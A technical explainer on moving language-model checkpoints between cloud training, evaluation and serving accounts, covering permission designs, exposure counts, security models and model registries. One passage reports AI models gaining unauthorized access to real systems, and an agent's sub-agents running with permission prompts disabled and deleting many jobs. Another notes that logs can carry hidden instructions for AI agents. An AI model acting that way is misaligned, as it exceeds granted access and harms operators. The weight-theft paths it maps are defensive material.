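# Moving AI model checkpoints between training, evaluation and inference accounts without breaking isolation

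## What a checkpoint is and why it moves between accounts

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts these weights in small steps until the model predicts text well and does the tasks its developer cares about. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the training software saves during training, with or without the extra data needed to resume from that point.

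Developers that rent computing from a cloud provider commonly train models in one account, evaluate them in a second and run them to answer requests, which is called inference or serving, in a third. An account is the provider's unit of isolation. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses that name, while Google Cloud calls it a project and Microsoft Azure calls it a subscription. Developers separate the accounts so that a break-in to one does not expose the others. But they create the weights in the training account and use them in the others, so checkpoints have to move between accounts, and some person or machine needs permission to move them. That permission often remains after the transfer, and an intruder who finds it can use it to reach the training account.

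### What a checkpoint contains

Serving software commonly reads each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a model with one trillion parameters needs 2 terabytes (TB) for its weights alone. Some developers round the weights further for serving, to 8 or 4 bits, which reduces the total to 1 TB or 0.5 TB.

A checkpoint for resuming training is about seven times as large. The reason is the optimizer, the algorithm that decides how far to move each weight at each step. The usual choice is Adam. For every weight *w*, Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient *g* (how steeply the model's error changes as that weight changes) and one of the gradient's square:

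*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

*w* ← *w* − η · *m* / (√*v* + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ are constants below 1 that set how slowly old values fade from the averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The full algorithm adds a correction that matters in the first steps. Training software typically stores *m* and *v* as 32-bit numbers. It also keeps a 32-bit "master" copy of *w*, because many of the steps are too small for a 16-bit number to record. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a change of less than about 0.2 percent of a weight is lost to rounding.

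| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size at one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit master weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of the gradient | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

The 14 TB figure reflects common practice, and a training checkpoint can be smaller. The 16-bit copy is redundant because rounding the master weights reproduces it, and a newer optimizer such as Muon keeps one running average instead of two for most of a model's weights. Even with these savings, a checkpoint for further training is much larger than one for use.

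Alongside these bulk files, a checkpoint contains some very small ones, which hold the settings that describe the model's architecture, the vocabulary it uses to split text into pieces, and the position in the training data. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that a thief who has the weights needs only computing power for inference and knowledge of the architecture to run the model. Inference is cheap (RAND put it at under half a cent per thousand tokens, against reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4), and the settings files in a complete checkpoint directory supply the architecture.

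RAND also counted size as an advantage for the defender, because copying terabytes is easier to notice. Such a copy stands out on a quiet network, but less so in an account that receives a 2 TB checkpoint several times a day for testing, where one more copy looks routine.

### What an account isolates

Accounts mainly separate identities. A user or machine role in the serving account has no power over anything in the training account until an administrator grants it some. On AWS, both accounts must allow the access: the training account has to admit the outside role, and the serving account has to permit its role to use that access. Storage works the same way, because each bucket (a named container for files) and each encryption key belongs to one account. Private networks in different accounts are not connected by default. Each account also produces its own audit log, which a careful developer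 forwards to a separate logging account so that an intruder with administrator rights cannot erase it.

Permissions provide most of the isolation for checkpoints, because network separation protects them less than one might expect. Requests to cloud storage go through the provider's own interface, so a role with the right permission can read a bucket in another account even when no private network route connects the two accounts.

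Separate accounts also do little against an intruder who gains control at a level above them. In Azure, many subscriptions can share the directory that holds users and machine identities. In Google Cloud, a permission granted at the organization level applies to every project. In AWS, accounts that a company creates through its central management account come by default with a role that gives the management account full control over them.

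Training, evaluation and serving are kept separate because they face different people and run different software. Researchers in the training environment need to run new code every day, often with broad rights over the data. Evaluation machines run whatever a test calls for, including programs that the model under test has just written. The serving environment takes requests from strangers and has to be reachable at all hours because customers expect it to be. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a proposal for scrambling the layout of weights in accelerator memory, contrasts training, which keeps constantly changing parameters on a few tightly managed clusters, with serving, where the same fixed checkpoint sits for long periods on rented hardware in many places. Its description of training as transient fits the chips' memory but not the storage behind them. A run that saves every four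 hours for 90 days writes 540 checkpoints, which at 14 TB each is about 7.6 petabytes, and even a developer who deletes most of them keeps a long history in the training account.

### When weights have to cross

Developers most often move checkpoints between accounts to test a model during training. They want to know whether a run is going well long before it ends, so they send intermediate checkpoints to the evaluation account, perhaps many times in one run.

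Release happens far less often but gets much more attention. Promotion is the approved movement of a checkpoint from one environment to the next. Most procedures are written for promotion from training or evaluation to serving, when the version is known, the date is set, and people are available to approve the move.

Rollback is harder to plan for because a new version can fail at any time while serving customers, and the operators then want the previous one back within minutes. If the old checkpoint is no longer in the serving account, they must fetch it from the archive. Giving the serving environment permanent read access to the archive is a convenient way to ensure they can.

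As demand grows, the developer rents machines in another region or from another provider, and the served checkpoint has to be copied there. But when RAND (2024) announced its study, one of its top recommendations was to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of systems with access control and monitoring. A company with customers on several continents can only partly follow that advice. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, one reason Anthropic gives for weight security getting harder is that new computing capacity is coming online across providers whose security is unevenly mature.

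In these transfers, the receiver reads from the sender's storage (a pull), the sender writes to the receiver's storage (a push), or the two exchange files through a third, transit account. Any of these methods can leave behind a standing channel, which is a permission or connection between environments that stays usable when no promotion is under way.

None of the four occasions requires the optimizer state. Evaluators, customers and operators who roll back a release need only the 2 TB of weights. A developer needs the full 14 TB only when moving a training run to another training cluster. A rule that lets weights but not optimizer files leave the training account hinders almost no one, but it is easy to forget when both are in the same folder.

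### What an intruder could reach

If an intruder takes over a machine in the serving environment, it is prudent to assume they can get at the served copy of the weights, because the machine must hold at least its share of them in memory. Account boundaries don't protect against this, or against the attacks Jain and colleagues consider, in which an attacker taps the connection between processor and accelerator or reads accelerator memory from a neighboring machine. Those attackers obtain raw bytes of the served model but no cloud credentials, so they compromise only that model.

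The machine has a role, and any program on it with sufficient rights can use that role's credentials. An intruder inside the machine's software can therefore read whatever the role can read. If isolation limits the role to one approved checkpoint, the intruder gains nothing new. But if the role can read the whole checkpoint bucket in the training account, because that was simpler to set up, the intruder gets everything the developer has ever saved there.

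Unreleased models are probably the largest part of that difference. Anthropic's August report describes one called Model 2, which the company has no current plans to release externally, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that the company described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest Anthropic model that outsiders could use at the time. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Staff use Model 2 internally, so some serving environment runs it too. If internal and public serving share an account, the boundary around the training account no longer protects Model 2.

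Variants without safeguards need a more careful argument, because some of a public model's safeguards are outside its weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. ai.rud.is reports that the preceding pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, have identical weights, and that Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers, which are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. A thief who copies those weights from a public server can run them without the classifiers. Isolation can still keep the thief from getting a model whose weights lack the training to refuse, either a checkpoint from before that training or a version the developer trained to comply with everything for testing.

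The optimizer state in an intermediate checkpoint is less useful to a thief than its size suggests. It lets the thief continue the run exactly from the checkpoint, but someone with only the weights can restart Adam, and its running averages will rebuild over roughly 1/(1 − β₂) steps. That is about 1,000 steps at β₂ = 0.999 and 20 at 0.95, the value many language-model runs use. The thief would still lack the data and the computing power.

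A channel that permits writing as well as reading adds a risk, because an intruder could alter a checkpoint that the developer will later train further or release.

People can use a model without holding its weights. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key (a password for programs) that gave access to Mythos Preview and other models. Mythos Preview was reachable for about two weeks, but the boundary between using the model and holding its weights held, and nobody obtained any weights.

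An AI model can also be the intruder. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how models being evaluated without cyber safeguards in a misconfigured test environment gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The August report describes an internal case. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission prompts switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to check. Switching off those prompts stops the agent software from asking its user for permission, but it doesn't affect the cloud provider's permission checks, which is a good reason to put the boundary there.

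### How well developers protect weights now

The usual yardstick comes from RAND's 2024 study, which defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each is a set of measures meant to stop one class of attacker, from amateurs with a small budget at SL1 to the most capable nation-states at SL5. SL5 now has a draft standard, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a design for it. The levels draw on a list of 38 ways to attack, and the study estimates how likely each class of attacker is to succeed at each one. An amateur has an estimated chance of under 20 percent of exploiting an existing vulnerability in a model's machine learning software, while a top state has a chance of over 80 percent. These estimates are rounded averages of expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, and most of those who commented on the estimates did so for a minority of the attacks. RAND offers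 the levels as guidelines rather than as a compliance scheme. They cover only theft, so a high level is little evidence that a checkpoint is safe from tampering.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published two years later on August 25, 2026, describes the middle level in much more detail. It lists 262 controls adapted from NIST Special Publication 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, with a focus on organized criminals and insiders. RAND thinks a developer can put the controls in place step by step within six to twelve months.

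In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL3 or just below it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, which carries the Reuters summary, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and says Reuters could not verify it. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, as saying that neither is fully at SL3 and that SL3 is well short of what defending against a state like China would require. OpenAI responded that it has many layers of protection and uses AI in them, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*.

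The exact rating therefore rests on thin evidence, but Anthropic itself says its defenses would not hold against a capable state. Those defenses follow a standard called ASL-3, which belongs to the company's own scale of AI Safety Levels and is different from RAND's SL3. In its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic already aimed the security measures at non-state attackers. According to a summary by ai.rud.is, the August 2026 report covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies but excludes sophisticated insiders and states with novel chains of exploits, and adds that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar of defending against them. Excluding those insiders would fit a rating just below SL3, though RAND and Anthropic may mean different things by insiders.

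The same report lists ten controls, several of which apply to moving checkpoints: two-person approval for access to weights, network segmentation, limits on outgoing bandwidth, restrictions on where cloud storage can be located, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud identities. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so an outsider can't tell whether the segmentation between training and serving is one of the six.

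Rosen told the Financial Times that higher security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening the supply chain and limiting what employees can access, and that this would slow the work on models. Narrowing the permissions between accounts is easier, since it mostly uses features the cloud providers already sell. Until those other measures are in place, a developer has to plan for a state-backed intruder getting into the serving environment and testing what that environment's roles can read.

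## Who holds the permission: pulling, pushing and transit accounts

What an intruder in the serving environment can reach depends largely on which account received a permission when the developer last promoted a checkpoint.

Promotion always moves weights from the training account to the serving account, but a role in either account can hold the permission for the transfer. In a pull, an administrator of the training account lets a role in the serving account read training's storage, so access runs in the opposite direction to the weights. In a push, an administrator of the serving account lets a role in the training account write to serving's storage, and access runs in the same direction as the weights. A diagram with one arrow from training to serving fits both cases, so a reviewer can approve a pull as a one-way link and miss that the serving account can read the entire training bucket.

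### Measuring exposure

An account's exposure is the copies it holds plus every object it can read through permissions, followed from account to account. For an account *a*:

*E*(*a*) = *H*(*a*) ∪ { objects that some role in *R*(*a*) can read }

*H*(*a*) is the set of checkpoints in the account's own storage. *R*(*a*) contains the account's own roles and every role, in any account, that they can take on directly or through other roles. Suppose a serving role can take on a deployment role in a shared tools account, and the deployment role can read the training bucket. Every checkpoint in that bucket is then part of the serving account's exposure, even though no rule in the training account mentions serving.

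The right to change a bucket's access rules or to start a copying job can amount to permission to read, even though its name doesn't suggest it. Biba (1977), in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, pointed out the first case in Multics, an early shared operating system, where anyone who could modify a directory could give themselves access to everything beneath it. In the second case, if a serving role can ask a deployment job for any checkpoint by name, an intruder using that role can have the job read the checkpoint and deliver it. Biba called such a chain, in which each program reads one object and writes the next, an information transfer path.

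This measure is an upper bound because it assumes that the intruder controls the whole account. A single machine's role will usually reach less. The measure also covers only what an account can read, so what it can overwrite needs a separate count, which matters most for a push.

### How each transfer works

In AWS's published instructions for training a model in one account and running it in another, the deployment account pulls the model. The developer creates an encryption key in the training account and shares it with the deployment account, because AWS does not let accounts share the default storage key. The developer then creates a role in the deployment account with permission to read one named model file and use the key. Back in the training account, the developer adds a bucket policy, a set of access rules attached to the bucket, that lets the role read that file. The role can then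 read the model and start serving it.

The file permission in this example is as narrow as it can be. The key permission is wider than a pull needs, because it allows encrypting as well as decrypting and covers everything encrypted under that key. The role still needs access to an encrypted file to read it, but if someone later widens the bucket policy, the key permission won't stop the role from reading the other checkpoints. The example also has no end date, so the role keeps its access until someone removes it.

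A small edit can widen the policy. A rule for reading objects can name particular objects or, with "/\*" after the bucket's name, cover all of them, as AWS explains in its advice on copying between buckets. A large checkpoint is usually many files, so in practice the developer grants access to a folder, which AWS allows if the folder's name comes before the asterisk. If the developer leaves out the slash and writes "step-1000\*" instead of "step-1000/\*", the rule also covers the checkpoint from step 10,000.

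To set up a push, the serving account's administrator creates a bucket for arrivals and lets one training role put objects there. If the bucket is encrypted with the serving account's own key, the training role also needs permission to use that key, a step AWS flags in its copying instructions. The training role then reads from its own storage and writes to the new bucket. It doesn't need to read or list anything in the serving account, and the serving account receives no permissions on the training account.

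According to AWS's *Bucket owner granting permissions to objects it does not own*, an account that pushes a file into another account's bucket owns the file by default, and the bucket's owner may be unable to read it. AWS has since changed the default for new buckets, so that the bucket's owner also owns the files uploaded to it. In an older bucket, the training account may still own the production weights in serving's storage, in which case serving's bucket policy doesn't apply to them. Uploading the weights with a setting that gives the bucket owner full control lets serving read them but does not transfer ownership. AWS notes that the bucket owner must also change the bucket's ownership setting to transfer ownership.

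With a transit account, the training account writes the checkpoint to a third account's bucket, the serving account reads it from there, and a cleanup job deletes it. AWS's *Bucket owner granting cross-account permission to objects it does not own* describes a similar setup, in which the bucket's owner uses a role to give another account temporary read access to objects. The role's trust policy controls which account can assume the role, and its access policy controls what the role can do.

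The training account must have permission to write to the transit account, and the serving account must have permission to read from it. If the transit account's job reads from training instead, an intruder in the transit account can reach training. If serving can also assume that job's role, an intruder in serving can reach the training bucket too, so the transit account adds a step without isolating training from serving. During cleanup, an ordinary delete leaves the earlier version in place if the bucket keeps old versions.

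### An example with 200 checkpoints

Suppose the training bucket holds 200 checkpoints of 2 TB each. The developer promotes one each month, and the serving account keeps only the current one. In the first month, an intruder in serving could read the following:

| Arrangement | Checkpoints in reach | Never promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Read grant on the whole bucket | 200 | 199 |
| Read grant on the promoted checkpoint only | 1 | 0 |
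| Push | 1 | 0 |
| Transit account, emptied after each use | 1 | 0 |

The last three come out equal because serving has to hold the promoted checkpoint anyway, so a carefully limited pull exposes no more than a push. But mistakes have different consequences. With a pull, one misplaced asterisk gives serving access to 199 unreleased checkpoints, and nobody notices because the system keeps working. With a push, the equivalent mistake lets training write to more of serving's storage than it should, which risks tampering rather than theft.

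Neglecting cleanup exposes fewer checkpoints than granting broad access. After a year of promotions in which nobody removed old grants, deleted old copies or emptied the transit bucket, the intruder could read 12 checkpoints under any of the narrow arrangements, and the developer had approved all 12 for release. The bucket-wide grant would still expose 188 that were never promoted, plus everything training had saved since, because it covers future files automatically. A grant on a single file can also expose future checkpoints if the file has a name like "latest", because whatever the training job saves under that name becomes readable in serving.

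If the transit account carries only releases, an intruder there finds one checkpoint during each promotion and nothing between promotions. If it also carries intermediate checkpoints to evaluation several times a day, an intruder who waits can collect unreleased models, so evaluation transfers need their own transit account.

### How long a grant stays open

The count can include time by adding up the hours for which each checkpoint is readable. In a 720-hour month, a bucket-wide grant that stays open gives 200 × 720 = 144,000 checkpoint-hours, while one open for two hours gives 400. For a grant on one checkpoint, the figures are 720 and 2, but closing that grant early does little to reduce exposure, because the intruder can read the serving account's own copy of the same checkpoint all month.

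The chance that an intruder finds the grant open also depends on how long they stay, which checkpoint-hours don't measure. Suppose an intruder breaks in at a random moment and stays *d* hours, and the grant opens for *w* hours once every 30 days (720 hours). The chance that the stay overlaps the opening is about (*d* + *w*)/720, capped at 1. For a one-day stay and a two-hour grant, that is 26/720, or 3.6 percent, compared with 100 percent for a grant that is always open. An intruder who stays all month is certain to be there when the two-hour grant opens. Short grants therefore work well against brief intrusions and poorly against the patient, state-backed intruder that a developer has to plan for. They also give no protection if the intruder can start a promotion and open the grant themselves.

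Over a connection carrying 100 gigabits per second, an intruder could copy 90 TB in two hours, or 45 of the 200 checkpoints. Copying all 200 would take almost nine hours. A short grant on the whole bucket therefore limits the theft, but it is still a poor substitute for a narrow grant, because losing 45 models is serious and an intruder with many machines can copy faster.

A permission should include its own end time, so that closing it doesn't depend on someone remembering to remove it. AWS policies can include an end time, which AWS checks at every request. Deleting a role's trust policy instead doesn't end access immediately, because temporary credentials that AWS has already issued keep working until they expire, by default after an hour.

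### The paths that lead back

Taking away serving's permission to read training does not cut all the connections between them. Developers want information from the serving environment, and both environments usually depend on some of the same services. Four paths commonly remain:

- Serving machines send back results such as error rates, test scores and conversations that the developer may use in later training. If a serving role writes these directly into a training bucket, an intruder can plant false data. If its permission covers the whole bucket, the intruder can overwrite checkpoints too.
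- Logs contain text that the intruder may have written. A program in training that processes them has to handle that text safely, and an AI agent that reads them to diagnose a fault may follow instructions hidden in them.
- An approval flag is only a few bytes, but an automated pipeline may respond to it by starting a job with training's permissions. Writing the flag then amounts to starting the job.
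- Shared services include the login system, the store for passwords and keys, the code repository and monitoring software installed on both sides. If serving can read a training credential from a shared store, its exposure includes whatever that credential opens, whichever way the developer moves checkpoints.

Serving should write results and logs to its own storage, and a separate job with no other rights should check them and pass them on. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the draft standard for the highest level on RAND's scale, requires something similar for data from outside the organization, which must wait in an isolated staging area and pass screening before it continues. Output from machines that take requests from strangers should be treated with the same suspicion. Thiergart and colleagues concede that reliably detecting malicious content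 is an unsolved research problem, so the checking job is safer if it accepts only a narrow format, such as numbers within a fixed range, and forwards as little free text as possible.

Shared services are harder to fix because running two of each is expensive. The credential store is the best one to split first, because a training credential that can be read from serving defeats every other measure here.

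### Reading up and writing up

Bell and LaPadula studied this problem for the US military in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). They described a computer as subjects (running programs) that access objects (files and other data), each with a classification. They defined a compromise as access by a subject that lacks the clearance or the need to know. The need-to-know condition fits checkpoints well, because the serving account's operators may be trusted with any of the company's models, but their machines need only the one they serve.

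The Bell-LaPadula model has two main rules. A subject may not read an object classified above its own level ("no reading up"), and it may not write to an object below its level, because it could copy secrets there. Bell (1974) justified the second rule in *Secure Computer Systems* by pointing out that once a program puts higher-level information into a lower-level object, the system's record of that object's level is wrong and the system has lost control of the information. For example, a serving bucket labeled "released models" is mislabeled once it contains an unreleased one.

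Those rules protect secrecy. Biba reversed them to protect data from corruption. Each subject and object gets an integrity level, meaning how far others can rely on it. A subject may not write to an object above its own level, because it could corrupt something more trusted. It also may not read an object below its level, because bad data could corrupt the subject. A further rule stops a subject from starting any program more trusted than itself. An approval flag breaks this rule when it triggers a job in training. Biba proposed several policies, but Young notes in the university lecture *Modeling Integrity* that only this strict version had much lasting influence, and it is the one people now mean by "the Biba model".

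If training ranks above serving on both scales, the rules apply to the transfers like this:

| Transfer | Bell-LaPadula | Biba |
|---|---|---|
| Serving reads from training (pull) | Forbidden: reading up | Allowed |
| Training writes to serving (push) | Forbidden: writing down | Allowed |
| Serving writes results into training | Allowed | Forbidden: writing up |
| Training reads serving's logs | Allowed | Forbidden: reading down |

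Each row contains a prohibition, so enforcing both models with these labels would stop everything, including promotion. Ray (2018) explains in lecture notes on combining the models that, in general, no information flows between levels if one label serves for both secrecy and integrity. Ray therefore gives each object two independent labels. With λ for the secrecy level and ω for the integrity level, a subject *S* may read an object *O* only if λ(*S*) ≥ λ(*O*) and ω(*S*) ≤ ω(*O*). It may write to *O* only if λ(*S*) ≤ λ(*O*) and ω(*S*) ≥ ω(*O*).

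Promotion can then be described as a change of label. An unreleased checkpoint is high on both scales. On approval, someone lowers its secrecy level and leaves its integrity level high. The new label gives sensible permissions for production weights. Serving, which is low on both scales, may now read the checkpoint but not alter it, because serving's integrity level is too low. Training may not alter it either, because that would be writing to a lower secrecy level.

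Promotion is therefore a deliberate downgrade, which the rules for ordinary programs don't allow. Bell exempted trusted subjects from the rule against writing down, but only if someone first shows that these subjects will not mix information of different levels. That would be very hard to show for a role that can read all 200 checkpoints and write anywhere in serving, and much easier for a small program that copies one named checkpoint after verifying its approval.

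Who may change the labels matters as much as the rules themselves. McLean (1987) discussed an imaginary "System Z", which grants any request by first lowering everything to the lowest security level. System Z protects nothing, yet it satisfies the Bell-LaPadula definition of a secure system. Some defenders of Bell-LaPadula replied that it implicitly forbids changing levels. McLean answered that it contains no such ban and would be too restrictive with one. AI developers can't ban downgrades either, because a checkpoint has to leave training to reach users. They therefore have to control who performs the downgrades. Thiergart and colleagues adopt a US government control that calls for trustworthy mechanisms to change labels. They also require two people to authorize operations on protected weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

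### Speed, and the risk from training

Some operators reasonably prefer to pull because they need weights quickly when scaling out, rolling back or recovering from a machine restart. If the serving account can read the training account's storage directly, they don't have to wait for another team or for a push job that may be broken.

But all these cases need only quick access to a model the developer has already approved, which a copy in the serving account provides. The developer moves each version across the boundary once, and machines then load it from serving's own bucket. A machine with a 100-gigabit connection can read 2 TB in under three minutes. Keeping the previous version for rollback raises serving's exposure in the example from one checkpoint to two, both already released. Going back further would require a new promotion and take longer. That seems an acceptable tradeoff for removing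 a permanent grant on the other 198 checkpoints. Keeping more copies fits less well with RAND's advice to keep weights on few systems, though every extra copy is of a model that serving already holds.

Push has a different weakness. An intruder who takes over the training account can use its write permission to replace the production weights and serve customers an altered model. Because the training account runs so much new code, a developer might reasonably give it a lower integrity level than production. A push would then violate the Biba model's rule against a less trusted subject writing to a more trusted object.

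The usual solution is a quarantine bucket, which is the only bucket training may write to. Serving machines never load from it. A role in the serving account checks the checkpoint's signature and copies the checkpoint into the production bucket. That role should make its own copy before checking, or block further writes, because otherwise an intruder in the training account could swap the file between the check and the copy. The signing key must be kept outside the training account so that the intruder can't produce a valid signature.

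Pulling carries the same risk, because an intruder in training can alter the file before serving reads it. Serving will then fetch the altered version even though its permission works as intended. A developer who pulls therefore needs the same check on arrival, but pushing has the advantage that serving never holds a permission on training. Pulling with a narrow, short-lived permission is still reasonable where pushing is impractical, for instance because the serving account's owner won't accept outside writes.

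## Model registries and the storage access behind them

A developer with 200 checkpoints needs a record of which ones passed their tests, who approved them and where the files are. Developers usually keep this record in a model registry, a catalogue of model versions. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each include one in their machine learning platforms, and a team in one account can use it to share a model with a team in another. To run the model, the second team's account must be able to read the weights as well as the catalogue entry, so somebody has to grant it access to the storage too. That access usually remains in place after the deployment.

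### What an entry holds

In SageMaker, Amazon's machine learning platform, the registry consists of model groups, each containing numbered versions of one model. According to AWS's *Register a Model Version*, a developer creates a version by supplying the storage address of the weights and the address of a container image, which packages the serving software with everything it needs to run. The request also sets an approval status and lists the data formats the model accepts and returns. A description and test metrics are optional.

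AWS can fill in much of the rest from MLflow, an open-source tool for recording training experiments. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Govern models with MLflow and Amazon SageMaker AI Model Registry sync*, a copy of a two-part AWS post from September 2026, explains that registering a model in MLflow can automatically create the SageMaker entry. The entry includes the training settings, the location of the training data, the test results and a record of which experiment and image the model came from. AWS leaves this synchronization off by default.

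The weights stay in a storage bucket, and the registry entry is a small amount of text that includes their address, even for a 2 TB checkpoint. Someone who can read the entry but not the bucket can't get the weights. They may still learn that the model exists, how well it scored and where its training data is stored, which reveals a lot about an unreleased model.

An approval also applies to the address rather than the file. If someone replaces the weights at that address after the review, the entry still shows an approved version, and the next deployment loads the replacement. The image in AWS's example has the same weakness because its address ends in "latest", a label that developers usually move to each new image. Recording digests of the weights and the image would reveal a swap if the serving side checks them before loading.

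### The permissions behind a shared SageMaker entry

An account that owns a model has to grant access to four resources before another account can deploy the model. The sample code in AWS's *Deploy a Model from the Registry with Python* attaches access rules to the model group, the bucket and the image repository, and adds a permission on the encryption key. Each grant covers the whole deploying account rather than a single role, so that account's administrators can pass the access on to any role they choose.

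| Resource | What AWS's sample allows | What a deployment needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model group | View, list and update every version; create deployable models from them | View one version and create a deployable model from it |
| Bucket | Every operation on every object | Read the approved version's files |
| Image repository | Every operation | Download one image |
| Encryption key | Decrypt, and create new keys for encrypting data | Decrypt |

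The bucket rule lets the other account read, overwrite and delete every object in the bucket, including checkpoints that nobody registered. The account can't list the bucket's contents, because the rule covers the objects and not the bucket itself, but an intruder can look up the address of each registered version in the registry. Unregistered checkpoints are safer only if their names are hard to guess, and someone who has seen "step-1000" can easily guess "step-2000".

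The image repository is a less obvious danger. If the serving account is allowed every operation on it, an intruder there could upload an image under a tag that other accounts use. If the training account then runs that image, perhaps to test a model before release, the intruder can run code in the training account with the test job's permissions, without having touched a checkpoint.

The sample gives permission to use the encryption key through a grant, which AWS stores separately from the key's policy. A reviewer who later reads only the policy won't see the grant, which lasts until someone withdraws it.

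AWS also publishes a narrower sample policy for a training account that registers its models in a separate registry account. It lets the registry account read the bucket and download images, but not change either. The whole account can still read the whole bucket, whereas AWS's instructions for pulling a file without a registry limit access to one role and one file.

Access can also spread within the serving account. AWS suggests its ready-made full-access policy for roles that deploy models, and according to HKU SPACE AI Hub, this policy covers every bucket with "sagemaker" in its name. If the training bucket has such a name and grants the serving account access, every serving role with that policy can read the bucket without anyone approving the roles individually.

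The four permissions don't expire when the deployment finishes. The developer also has a reason to keep them, because the registry entry still points to the training account's bucket, and every later deployment or rollback from that entry has to read the bucket again. If the serving account copies the weights into its own bucket and creates its own registry entry for them, the developer can revoke all four permissions as soon as the copy is complete.

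### Seeing a model and using it

AWS Resource Access Manager (RAM) is a more convenient way to share the registry entry itself. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Registry now supports cross-account machine learning (ML) model sharing* (2024) announced that an administrator can use RAM to share a registered model with particular accounts or with everyone in the organization.

AWS's *Cross-account discoverability* distinguishes two kinds of permission. Discoverability lets another account see a shared model group, while accessibility lets it use the group, for instance to register or deploy a version. The distinction is useful for evaluation staff who need to know which versions exist but don't need to deploy them. Sharing with the whole organization is a poor default for unreleased models because the organization normally includes the serving account.

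RAM shares the registry entries but not the weights. In the September 2026 post, the administrator still has to write a bucket policy by hand, and without it the researcher's upload fails before registration begins. When the administrator deletes the RAM share at the end of a project, the entries disappear from the other account, so the connection appears to be gone. But the bucket policy remains until someone removes it, which the post's cleanup instructions list as a separate step.

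### A central hub or isolated development accounts

The second part of the post, also at HKU SPACE AI Hub, compares two ways to connect several development accounts, where teams train models, to a central account that governs releases. AWS calls the central account the hub.

In the centralized design, the hub owns one MLflow application and shares it with the development accounts through RAM. AWS announced this option in *Amazon SageMaker AI announces serverless MLflow capability for faster AI development* (2025). When a researcher registers a model, the weights go into the hub's bucket and the entry appears in the hub's registry. After a governance officer reviews and approves the model, the hub shares the model group back so that the development account can deploy from it.

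The hub's bucket policy has to let each development account read, write and list the bucket. Unless the developer restricts each team to its own folder, an intruder in one development account can read and overwrite every team's registered models. Developers can now encrypt MLflow's data with a key they manage themselves, but AWS's *SageMaker MLflow now supports customer managed keys* (2026) states that the key must be in the same account as the MLflow application. The key therefore has to be in the hub account, and a training team can't keep it in its own.

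The serving account also gets more access than it needs. Whichever account deploys the model must be able to read the hub's bucket, which also holds candidates the officer has rejected or not yet reviewed. AWS's older design, *Build a cross-account MLOps workflow using the Amazon SageMaker model registry*, has the same problem. It gives the deploying account read-only access, which is better than the sample that allows everything, but that access covers the bucket that holds the older versions the shared registry keeps for rollback.

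The hybrid design gives each development account its own MLflow application and registry. When someone in that account approves a model, a workflow copies the weights into a bucket the hub owns. It also creates an entry in the hub that points to the copy and records which account and version the model came from. An officer in the hub then reviews the copy separately. Because the workflow pushes the weights to the hub, the development accounts don't need to read the hub's weights, and a serving account that deploys from the hub needs no permissions in the development accounts.

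The copying workflow in this design runs under the development account's own role, so the hub's bucket policy lets that account upload files and list the bucket. These permissions are looser than AWS's comparison describes, which is that no one writes to the hub and only approved copies enter it. Approval determines when the workflow runs, but the account can upload at any time. An intruder in the development account could upload an unapproved checkpoint, or replace one the officer had already approved by uploading a file under the same name. A quarantine bucket in the hub prevents this, as it does for any push.

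The officer's approval may not block deployment. In AWS's version, engineers deploy the locally approved model inside the development account, while the hub's approval serves as the central record. For the officer to be able to block a deployment, the developer has to serve the model from a different account that can deploy only approved copies from the hub.

AWS says the hybrid design costs more to operate and recommends it to companies in regulated industries. The extra work seems worth it for unreleased frontier models, mostly because candidates the development team rejects never enter a bucket that serving systems can read.

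### Copying in Google Cloud, hosting in Azure

Google's registry is part of Vertex AI, which Google's documentation now calls Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. To share a model with another project, a developer copies it there. Google Cloud's *Copy a model in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Model Registry* describes how the destination project pulls the model. The owner of the source project gives permission to the destination project's service agent, a machine identity that Google creates so that its services can act in a customer's project. By default, the service agent gets the role the platform uses for its general work, which allows more than copying requires.

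Google also describes a narrower option, in which the developer creates an identity whose only permission on the source project is to export models. According to Google Cloud's programming reference, however, such an identity needs the full service agent role, so a developer should test the narrower option before relying on it. Even the narrower permission applies to the whole source project, and so to every model in its registry.

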